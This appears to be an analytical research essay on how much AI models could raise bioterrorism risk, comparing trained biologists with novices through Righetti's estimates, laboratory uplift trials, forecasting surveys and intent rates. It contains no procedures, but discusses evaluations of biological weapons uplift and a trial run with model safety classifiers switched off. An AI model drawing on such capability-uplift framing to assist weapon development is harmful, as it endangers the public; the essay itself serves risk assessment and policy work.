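Experts account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, but novices account for about 88% of the risk AI adds. On these numbers, trained biologists are the main danger today, but AI would add risk mainly through people without their training.

Graduates outnumber PhDs 133 to one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, graduates would pose 133 times the risk. But a PhD is 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, which cuts that multiple to about seven. The PhDs' higher operational success rate cuts it to 2.7, and their higher intent rate cuts it to 0.27. Graduates as a group therefore pose about a quarter of the risk that PhDs do.

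With the AI system, a PhD is less than four times as likely as a graduate to succeed in the laboratory, so the graduates' advantage is still 37 to one after that step. It falls to 15 to one after the operational step and to about three to one after accounting for the difference in intent. Most of the reversal happens because the AI system narrows the gap in laboratory skill.

The rule that a group's added risk is its baseline risk × (m − 1) gives the same answer if m includes the change in intent. The system multiplies the PhDs' attack probability by 2, the graduates' by 22 and the others' by 20. Novices can therefore account for most of the added risk even if they start with only a quarter of the baseline risk.

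Two-thirds of the added risk comes from people with a science degree, who are close to the novices described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. The 200 million people with no such background add only a fifth, even though there are ten times as many of them. This weakens Amodei's picture of almost anyone becoming dangerous, but it fits a threshold aimed at people with a basic technical education quite well.

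The split also depends on whether the operational row in Righetti's summary tables gives success rates or failure rates. The row's label, the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", is almost certainly a mistake. It would make PhDs the most likely to fail, but his text explains that they should do better, and his detailed table calls almost the same numbers success rates. If 65% and 26% were failure rates, about 300,000 people would already be capable of an attack, far more than his median of 89,000.

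### Why the products differ from the simulated medians

Multiplying the central values gives 123,500 capable people before the AI system, while the simulations give a median of 89,000. The chance of an epidemic is similar, at 0.16% by multiplication and 0.15% in the simulations, but multiplication gives about 4,000 expected deaths per year, twice the simulated 2,000. After the AI system, multiplication gives 28,000 deaths instead of the simulated 14,000.

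The difference in deaths arises mainly because the distributions are lopsided. Righetti models deaths from an epidemic with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, and a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million. With that interval, the median is 1 million but the average is about 2.7 million. His central value of 2.5 million is therefore close to the average, and well over half of the simulations use a smaller number.

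Medians also don't add up the way averages do. His simulated medians for the yearly chance of an attack are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others, which add up to 0.5%, but his median for an attack by anyone is 1%. As a simpler example, suppose each of three groups independently has a 40% chance of posing a 1% risk, and otherwise poses none. The median risk for each group is zero, but the chance that at least one poses a risk is 78%, and the median of the total is 1%.

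This should make us cautious about the exact shares, but the pattern doesn't depend on the method. PhDs account for 70% of the sum of the simulated medians before the AI system, compared with 74% in the arithmetic above.

The "expected deaths" in his results are also medians, whereas expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, including the very bad ones. If his simulated results are roughly lognormal, as the intervals suggest, the averages would be about four times higher, at around 8,000 deaths per year without the AI system and 58,000 with it. The problem would then be considerably more serious than it appears from the headline figures, but the higher averages wouldn't help much in determining which group is responsible.

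### How much the split depends on the assumptions

The assumption that novices' intent doubles is the easiest to question. Righetti presents it as a judgement. One reviewer declined to raise the intent rates because doing so seemed "too speculative", and two others made the same point. Without the doubling, novices' share of the added risk falls from 88% to 78%. If intent doubled for both novices and PhDs, which would be consistent since PhDs' chances of success also double, novices' share would be 71%.

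Intent has a larger effect on the total. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 per year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%. They stay below 33,000 if only the graduates' intent rate rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 per year.

The finding that experts dominate the baseline risk is much less robust because it assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to make an attempt. If all three groups had the graduates' intent rate, PhDs would account for only 16% of the baseline risk, and novices for nearly all of the increase.

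His text also mentions an operational success rate of 50% for novices, although his table uses 26%. At 50%, the PhDs' share of the baseline risk would fall to 59%, and the novices' share of the added risk would rise to 93%.

Righetti assumes the ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success to ask what would follow if a trial found it. No one has observed such a rise, and his results are not evidence that AI systems produce it. Suppose the rise were smaller, the gain for others shrank in proportion, and PhDs still doubled their success rate. With no change in anyone's intent, novices would then add more risk than experts only if the graduates' rise exceeded about three percentage points. If novices' intent doubled, as he assumes, one point would be enough.

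So the conclusion would hold if novices gained less than ten points, but not if they gained almost nothing. A system that helped PhDs a great deal and graduates hardly at all would add most of its risk through experts. It is hard to know how much help a PhD would actually get, since the doubling of the experts' success rate is an assumption, as is the novices' gain.

Assuming that all attacks are equally deadly also overstates the novices' share of the risk, since several reviewers expected biologists to choose or prepare more dangerous viruses. PhDs' attacks would have to be 7.3 times as deadly as novices' for the two groups to add equal risk, or 3.5 times as deadly if nobody's intent changed.

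Righetti's second scenario shows how much severity can matter. In addition to the coaching, AI or another technology helps to discover a virus comparable to the one that caused COVID-19. He keeps the number of capable people the same but raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the damages to 10 million deaths. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 per year, with a 90% interval of 4,000 to 985,000. Discovery therefore adds 38,000 deaths per year, about three times as many as the coaching adds. He assumes that all three groups could use the virus. If only PhDs could, they would account for about 60% of the added risk instead of 12%.

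The answer also depends on the scenario, which excludes states and groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and had more than five members working on weapons of mass destruction. Righetti chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. That choice is reasonable, but it means the exercise compares the risk added by novices only with the risk added by trained biologists working alone or in tiny teams, not with the risk added by every kind of expert.

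The excluded groups wouldn't need to add much risk to change the result. If AI enabled them to cause one extra epidemic of the same average size every 136 years, people with expert help would account for as much added risk as novices. We have no comparable estimate for these groups, and he recommends analyzing them separately.

### Comparison with a larger survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that risk would change if language models had certain capabilities and if governments or companies took certain precautions.

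The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several new capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. On the question that Righetti considers closest to his main scenario, the estimated risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%.

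His own estimates, 0.15% and 1.05%, are about half as high. Some of the gap is expected, because the survey covered all human-caused epidemics, including laboratory accidents, while he counts only deliberate attacks by lone wolves. But the survey's death threshold was ten times higher, which should have made its figures lower. The two sets of estimates are therefore roughly compatible.

The estimates are also not independent. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used some of its answers to set his parameters, although he reports that he hadn't seen the 0.3% figure when he made his own estimate. But he set the laboratory success rate for PhDs at 20%, while the survey's median answers imply about 11%. With the lower rate, PhDs would account for 61% of the baseline risk instead of 74%.

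Unlike his 11 reviewers, the survey's respondents made their forecasts without seeing his estimates or his reasons for them. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts commonly expect a fivefold or sevenfold rise in risk, independently of his calculation, though their forecasts are still opinions about something that has never happened.

The respondents also thought that two precautions together could undo most of the rise, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Companies would keep the weights of the most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the major economies would make suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the respondents expected the risk to return close to its baseline, even if AI could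 enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths per year assumes no new safeguards.

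## How much AI raises a novice's chance of success

In the GovAI estimate, novices account for most of the added risk because Righetti assumes that AI would raise a science graduate's chance of making a virus from 1% to 11%. If AI didn't change that chance, the only extra attacks would come from people whom AI encouraged to try, no matter how many graduates there were.

Researchers have found that AI helps novices a lot on computer-based tests but little or not at all in laboratories. Any estimate of how much AI raises a novice's chance of success therefore depends heavily on why these results differ.

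### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so they were close to the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

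The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques, and their only instructions were the goal of each task. The scientists who assessed their work didn't know which group had produced it.

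Three of the five tasks formed a "core" sequence that stands in for making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
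| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the bottom row, is based on five people without AI and four with it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

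Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that the AI group's chance of success on a typical task was 1.42 times the other group's (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group.

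The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### How far this is from ten points

The AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's. The 95% interval, calculated from the raw counts, runs from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better. A true gain of ten points is therefore unlikely for these models and participants, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence about gains of two or three points.

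The statistical model also suggests a small rise. If AI multiplied the graduates' 1% chance by 1.32, they would gain about a third of a percentage point. At the top of the interval, they would gain 1.35 points. Graduates would need to gain about three points, more than twice as much, before novices added more risk than experts. This assumes that AI doubled the PhDs' success rate and changed nobody's intent.

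The trial was easier than the task in Righetti's threshold, making influenza from start to finish. The participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately. The harmless virus is also simpler to produce than influenza. So the 6.6% success rate with only the internet doesn't mean his 1% is too low.

The trial may also understate what AI can do. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti points out that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, or find tools that others had built on them. However, the participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells,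 which suggests that more practice with a chatbot wouldn't have been enough.

### Why novices do better on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that required only a computer. The study came from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio. Ten participants without a science background answered questions, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 with a technical background and programming experience did longer tasks, each under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

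The headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points, so novices with AI gave roughly 3.4 times as many right answers.

Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology problems, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, at 33% to the novices' 25%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also doesn't show that AI helps novices more than experts, because no experts took the tests with AI.

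The exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Even so, the result suggests that much of AI's value to novices on these tests comes from finding the right information, which is only one part of laboratory work.

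In a written test, an expert has already identified the problem, described it in the correct terms and set a clear standard for the answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason AI does so well on tests but helped their participants so little.

Another reason is arithmetical. Suppose a project requires both a correct plan and competent laboratory work, and AI raises a novice's chance of producing a correct plan from 5% to 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points. If 5% of novices can do the laboratory work, with or without AI, a novice's chance of doing both rises by 0.6 points, from 0.25% to 0.85%.

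### The dispute over hands-on skill

Whether AI can help with the laboratory work depends partly on how much of it relies on skills that are hard to put into words. Righetti found that experts disagree strongly. Some told him that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their speciality, because the work involves so much trial and error and physical technique. They noted that new students can need months to carry out a procedure even with supervision. Others thought most novices could succeed using online resources. They argued that the classic examples of hard-to-teach skills come from the 1980s and 1990s, and that kits, simpler methods and video tutorials have since made the work easier.

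The results of the eight-week trial partly support both sides. Novices could learn the most basic physical skills without a teacher. So many people failed the liquid-handling test at first that the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks, but more than three-quarters of each group eventually passed. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy.

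But few people completed the longer tasks, and AI's worst result was on assembling DNA, which depends heavily on planning. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the other group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Better models could correct mistakes like these without getting better at teaching physical technique, so the small effect in 2025 is less reassuring than it would be if poor technique had caused most of the failures.

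Biologists did not predict these results especially well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast for the core sequence was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters forecast 8% and 16%. The virologists' error runs against the idea that specialists exaggerate how hard their work is.

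A much smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had a more positive result for AI. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had done laboratory biology, attempted a standard exercise in making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

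If AI made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much AI helped. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. For the group without AI, Romero-Severson and colleagues give a total of three successes, but the ones they describe add up to two.

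The preparations for the study may be more informative than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers found the video and audio distracting and generally went back to reading text. Switching to o1 seemed to stop the red-button errors, but people then complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

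### Trials with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. METR notes that companies released four new frontier models during the eight-week trial. The trial's participants had Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with ASL-3 protections, and for the last two weeks they also had GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra came later.

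Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices used 2026 models. Reflection AI compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. It didn't check the plans in a laboratory. Even if Beam adds little beyond Kimi K3, both models could still help novices a good deal more than the internet does.

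Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect slow progress. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These predictions might be too low, since AI has improved on biology tests faster than most forecasters expected. The respondents had also just seen that their previous forecasts were too high, and may have overcorrected.

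The same people didn't think laboratory success would translate directly into outbreaks. They put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and would raise that to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would only about double their estimate of the risk.

### Most attackers would give up early

Trial participants were paid to attend, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Attackers would have to motivate themselves. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in at least one month of effort, 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years, so roughly half of those remaining would drop out each time the required time doubles.

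He based this curve on the planning times of past bomb and biological plots, data on how lone attackers prepared, and a survey of experts and superforecasters. As a sanity check, he also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The uncertainty is large, and his interval for the share who would last a year runs from 2% to 30%.

Patience matters a great deal for novices because they need time to learn. The median survey answer was that a science graduate without further help from AI would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining those answers with Righetti's curve gives a rough picture of who would succeed, if we ignore the small chance of success in under three months:

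| How long they persist | Share of graduates who try | Chance of success | Successes per 10,000 who try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 68% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 28 |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 56 |

The total is 97 successes per 10,000, close to Righetti's overall figure of 1%. About 87% of those successes come from people who last at least six months, while Righetti calculated 85%.

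AI therefore can't raise the overall success rate much by helping only the most patient people. If it enabled every graduate who lasted a year to succeed, and helped nobody else, the rate would reach only about 8%. To reach 11%, it would have to help novices succeed within a few months, before most gave up.

This also creates a problem for the GovAI estimate. Righetti's proposed threshold is a trial in which 11% of graduates succeed within three months, and he applies that rate to all graduates who try. But on his curve, only 32% of them would still be trying after three months. If 11% of those succeeded, the overall rate would be 3.5%, a rise of 2.5 points. People who carried on for longer would do better, but about 58% of those who lasted at least six months would have to succeed for the overall rate to reach 11%.

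The eight-week trial has the opposite problem, because its 39 sessions total 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while most of the successes in the table come from people who try for six months or more. We don't know whether AI would help more or less over a longer period. In the trial, AI helped people grow cells about six days sooner, which matters if attackers are impatient.

The trials offer little sign that AI also makes people more patient. In the laboratory, the groups with and without AI reported similar levels of frustration, and those with AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. In the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues found that novices expressed more frustration when they had AI.

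### Whether trained people gain more

Novices have the most to learn from AI but may be the worst at using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The eight-week trial found no clear sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but it could test this only on the task of growing cells, and all the participants were close to beginners.

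In January 2024 OpenAI reported an early trial that compared 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. They answered questions about planning a biological attack, using either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 higher among the students. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant and GPT-4 is long out of date, so this is weak evidence that experts gain more than students.

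Anthropic has since tested biologists with PhDs on written protocols as part of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but no plan was fully workable. The gain of 27 points is larger than the 12 points in the computer-based study of novices, but the tasks and the models were different. Scores on written work also don't measure how many more experts or novices would succeed in a laboratory.

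Whether AI raises the success rate of novices or experts by more percentage points depends on how hard the task is. On an easy task, most experts succeed anyway, so novices have more room to improve. On a very hard one, novices may start so far from success that even a lot of help leaves nearly all of them failing. Making a virus looks like the second kind of task, at least on Righetti's figures.

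For example, suppose that AI multiplied everyone's odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, the figure from the computer-based study. A PhD's chance would rise from 20% to 51%, a graduate's from 1% to 4%, and anyone else's from 0.1% to 0.4%. The PhD would gain 31 percentage points and the graduate only three. If Righetti's other numbers held and nobody's intent changed, experts would account for about 59% of the added risk, even though they are heavily outnumbered.

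A modestly larger effect on novices would reverse this. If AI multiplied novices' odds by a little over 5.5 and still multiplied experts' odds by 4.16, the two groups would add equal risk. The gap is much wider in Righetti's main scenario, where AI multiplies graduates' odds by about 12 and PhDs' odds by less than three. Checking whether AI raises novices' odds more than experts' would require giving novices and trained biologists the same laboratory task, with and without AI. Active Site says its method could be extended to PhD students, but METR warns that trials of experts will be substantially harder to run.

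## Whether intent, not skill, is what limits attacks

However much a model raises people's chance of making a weapon, it adds no risk if none of them wants one. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". He answered that most people are busy and don't want to do it.

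Even terrorists seldom want to kill as many people as possible, for reasons Righetti collected from interviews and earlier research. Many want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination can get it with far less work. A contagious disease would also kill people on the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Groups can also be wary of untried methods. Al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because it was so large and complex. Between 1970 and 2019, biological terrorism killed nine people.

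People who already have the skills don't seem to use them for attacks either. The United States trains thousands of biologists a year, and attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If so, giving the same skills to millions more people might change very little.

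### Three claims about intent

The objection can mean that intent is rare in every group, that it is rarer among novices than among experts, or that it is practically zero. These claims affect the argument from numbers in very different ways.

If intent is proportionally rarer in every group, the total risk falls but novices' share of it stays the same. If every intent rate were 30 times lower than Righetti assumes, the 12,000 deaths a year he expects a capable AI system to add would fall to 400, and novices would still account for 88% of them. A company might reasonably decide that 400 expected deaths don't justify costly safeguards, but it would have no reason to worry more about experts.

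If intent is rarer among novices than among experts, experts could add most of the risk despite their small numbers. This is the most serious objection to the argument from the number of possible attackers, but it depends on how common intent is in one group relative to the other, which nobody has measured.

If practically no one intends to attack, neither group adds any risk, but intent would have to be extraordinarily rare. With the AI system in Righetti's main scenario, about 1.1 million people could carry out an attack. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so each year, there would be one attack about every 900 years and one epidemic about every 4,400 years. He expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people on average, so that is still more than 500 expected deaths a year.

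The lack of attacks by biologists can't show that intent is this low. On Righetti's central values, about 19,500 people with PhDs could carry out an attack today. Suppose the number had been the same for 20 years, and each had a 0.3-in-a-million chance of trying per year, as he estimates. We would expect 0.12 attacks over that period, with an 89% chance of none. Two decades without an attack would only be good evidence against rates above about eight per million per year.

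There is also some direct evidence of the motive. Rose Hadshar, who compiled a database of organisations that sought weapons of mass destruction, judged that one would probably have pursued an epidemic weapon if biology had made it feasible, and that six others might have. Torres, who writes about existential risk, described 15 cases of people with some wish to destroy humanity or something close to it. Righetti thinks only about three of these are close parallels.

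### How Righetti estimated intent

Righetti's intent rate includes only people willing to spend at least a month working to cause a pandemic. It excludes those who say in a survey that a pandemic would be good, or who would press a button to start one, but wouldn't put in that work.

Righetti first looked at past attempts to get weapons. One database lists 13 individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Dividing six or seven people by 21 million graduates over 30 years gives about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. This rate could be too high, because few of these people wanted to start an epidemic, or too low, because the database misses many attempts. Righetti assumes that the two errors roughly cancel. Hadshar counted only cases that might have involved an epidemic weapon, which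 gives a rate of about 0.002.

Next, he compared epidemic terrorism with other kinds of violence and settled on the rate of plots to assassinate a US president, which he gives as 0.1 per million. This figure seems wrong. He divides the 32 plots he counts since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, but an adult population averaging 175 million over almost 80 years comes to about 14 billion person-years. In an appendix, he calculates the rate from the same 32 plots as one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, which is 40 times lower.

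Righetti also estimated the rate of attempts from people's beliefs. He started with the several hundred thousand Americans who, by his estimate, hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental views that could, in an extreme form, justify causing an epidemic. He then used data on other extremists to estimate how many would support violence, how many of those would act, and how many of those would choose a disease. His median estimate was one attempt every ten years in the United States. He treats this as an underestimate because it leaves out attackers with no ideology.

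Finally, he used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and superforecasters, who thought trained biologists were far more likely than other people to make an attempt. He suspects that some respondents misread the question, since two gave answers that imply one person in a thousand would make an attempt, and he treats the results as an upper limit.

| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million people per year |
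|---|---|
| Past attempts to get biological weapons | 0.01 |
| Plots against US presidents, as given in his main text | 0.1 |
| The same plots, as calculated in his appendix | 0.0025 |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 |
| Survey, PhDs | 10 |
| Survey, non-experts | 0.1 |
| Righetti's choice for PhDs | 0.3 (0.03–3) |
| Righetti's choice for STEM graduates | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) |
| Righetti's choice for others | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

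His rate for graduates looks high beside some of his own evidence. It is about twice the rate at which American adults commit public mass shootings, although he thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than such shootings. The comparison isn't exact, because his rate includes people who try for a month and give up, while the shooting figures include only completed attacks. But he concludes in his appendix that the average person has about a one-in-a-billion chance per year of making a serious attempt, or 0.001 per million. The rate he uses for graduates is 30 times higher and falls outside the appendix's range of uncertainty.

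These problems affect the total risk much more than the comparison between groups. If Righetti has overestimated everyone's intent by the same factor, the error doesn't change each group's share of the risk. The comparison does depend on his judgement that PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to make an attempt. The historical methods don't measure that ratio, and he gives little weight to the survey, which does.

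### Attempts that nobody records

Multiplying Righetti's pools of people by his intent rates gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide: two by people without science degrees, 0.6 by graduates and 0.045 by PhDs. Only about one attempt in 330 would succeed. So in his estimate, intent and skill both limit attacks.

This is about six times the number of attempts the database records by individuals seeking any biological agent other than a toxin. For his estimate to be right, most attempts must go unrecorded. That is plausible, because someone who fails in a garage and gives up may never be noticed. Local police in the United States also don't have to report every ideologically motivated crime.

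Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. This is only their opinion, and ricin doesn't cause epidemics, but the difference suggests that public records could miss most attempts. Government agencies with access to secret records may be able to make better estimates.

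Unrecorded attempts affect the comparison between novices and experts only if a larger share of one group's attempts goes unrecorded. Experts' attempts might be harder to spot, because a trained biologist may be better at hiding the work and has a plausible reason to own the equipment. Novices probably make more attempts that fail before anyone notices. It isn't obvious which group's attempts are missed more often.

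### When experts would add more risk

If AI changes people's chances of success as Righetti assumes but doesn't affect their intent, we can calculate how much more likely experts must be than novices to attempt an attack before the two groups add the same amount of risk.

The AI system raises PhDs' laboratory success rate from 20% to 40%. Since 65% of those who succeed in the laboratory would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, the number of capable PhDs rises by:

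> 150,000 × 20% × 65% = 19,500

For graduates, the laboratory rate rises by ten percentage points and the operational success rate is 26%:

> 20 million × 10% × 26% = 520,000

For everyone else, the laboratory rate rises by 0.9 points:

> 200 million × 0.9% × 26% = 468,000

Righetti assumes that people in this last group are a third as likely as graduates to attempt an attack, so they add as much risk as 156,000 graduates would. Altogether, novices add as much risk as 676,000 newly capable graduates. Experts and novices add equal risk if a PhD is about 35 times (676,000 ÷ 19,500) as likely as a graduate to attempt an attack.

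Righetti's ratio is ten, at which novices account for 3.5 times as much of the added risk as experts. The survey's median answers imply a ratio of about 100, at which experts account for nearly three times as much as novices. The next table shows novices' share of the added risk at different ratios. Its last column assumes, as Righetti does in his main scenario, that AI doubles novices' intent and does not change that of PhDs.

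| PhDs' intent rate ÷ graduates' | Novices' share, intent unchanged | Novices' share, novices' intent doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 78% | 88% |
| 35 | 50% | 68% |
| 100 | 26% | 42% |

With the doubling, the break-even ratio rises to about 73. If AI also doubled the PhDs' intent, it would fall to 24. These figures use the operational success rates in Righetti's main text. With the slightly different rates in his summary, the break-even ratio would be 43 if intent didn't change.

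At least one of the survey's figures is probably wrong. If PhDs made ten attempts per million people a year, we would expect about four successful attacks in 20 years from a pool of today's size, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But this doesn't rule out a ratio of 100, because the respondents could have exaggerated both groups' intent by the same factor.

Righetti's reviewers disagreed even about which group is more likely to attempt an attack. Four of the 11 thought people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, partly because they tend to have more money. Two argued the opposite, and one suggested that cuts to American science funding might be making scientists angrier. Another rejected the idea that people without science degrees are 30 times less likely than PhDs to make an attempt. If experts are less likely than novices to try, novices account for almost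 all the added risk, but if experts are 100 times more likely, they account for most of it. We have no good evidence to exclude either possibility.

### Whether AI would change who tries

The calculation so far treats intent and ability as separate, but people may not try because they expect to fail. Righetti points out that someone who expects a weapon to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. Biologists may also think of making a weapon more often, because they know it is possible. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters worked with anthrax.

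If experts try more often because they expect to succeed, a model that gives novices a similar chance of success should narrow the gap in intent, but the gap should remain if experts try more often because of their interests or personalities.

Righetti estimates that PhDs are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. As a rough calculation, suppose that the difference in success fully explains why PhDs are more likely to try. Each doubling of a person's chance of success would then make them about 70% more likely to try. The AI system would make novices about six times as likely to try, and PhDs 1.7 times as likely. An attack would occur about every six years, instead of every 18 in his main scenario, and novices would account for 91% of the added risk.

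The same reasoning applies if PhDs start out 100 times as likely as graduates to try. A ratio that large would mean people respond very strongly to their chance of success, so AI would greatly increase the number of novices who try, and novices would account for about three-quarters of the added risk. A large gap in intent therefore supports the objection only if most of the gap comes from something other than the chance of success.

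People respond to the chance of success they think they have, though, which could differ a lot from the real one. Publicity about AI and biological weapons might tempt novices to try even if the models were little help. Most of those attempts would fail and cause no deaths. But a useful model might attract few new attackers if hardly anyone knew how useful it was.

If Amodei is right that skill and destructive motive rarely coincide, AI would give the skill to people who have the motive. Novices would then be more likely than experts to want an attack, the reverse of Righetti's ratio. Transformer notes that the average American mass shooter is a man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise, and asks whether such a man would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he could.

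I'd be wary of assuming that a person with a violent motive would attempt a biological attack. A shooting takes far less skill and patience than months of laboratory work, and someone who wants to kill people soon may never begin that work. Many more people could therefore have violent motives than would persist with it. Amodei's argument becomes stronger if AI greatly shortens the work, because people who would otherwise choose easier kinds of violence might then choose a biological attack.

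### What terrorism scholars disagree about

Biosecurity researchers usually explain the lack of epidemic terrorism by saying that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. This explanation involves both skill and intent, and the historical record can't easily separate them. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the real barrier.

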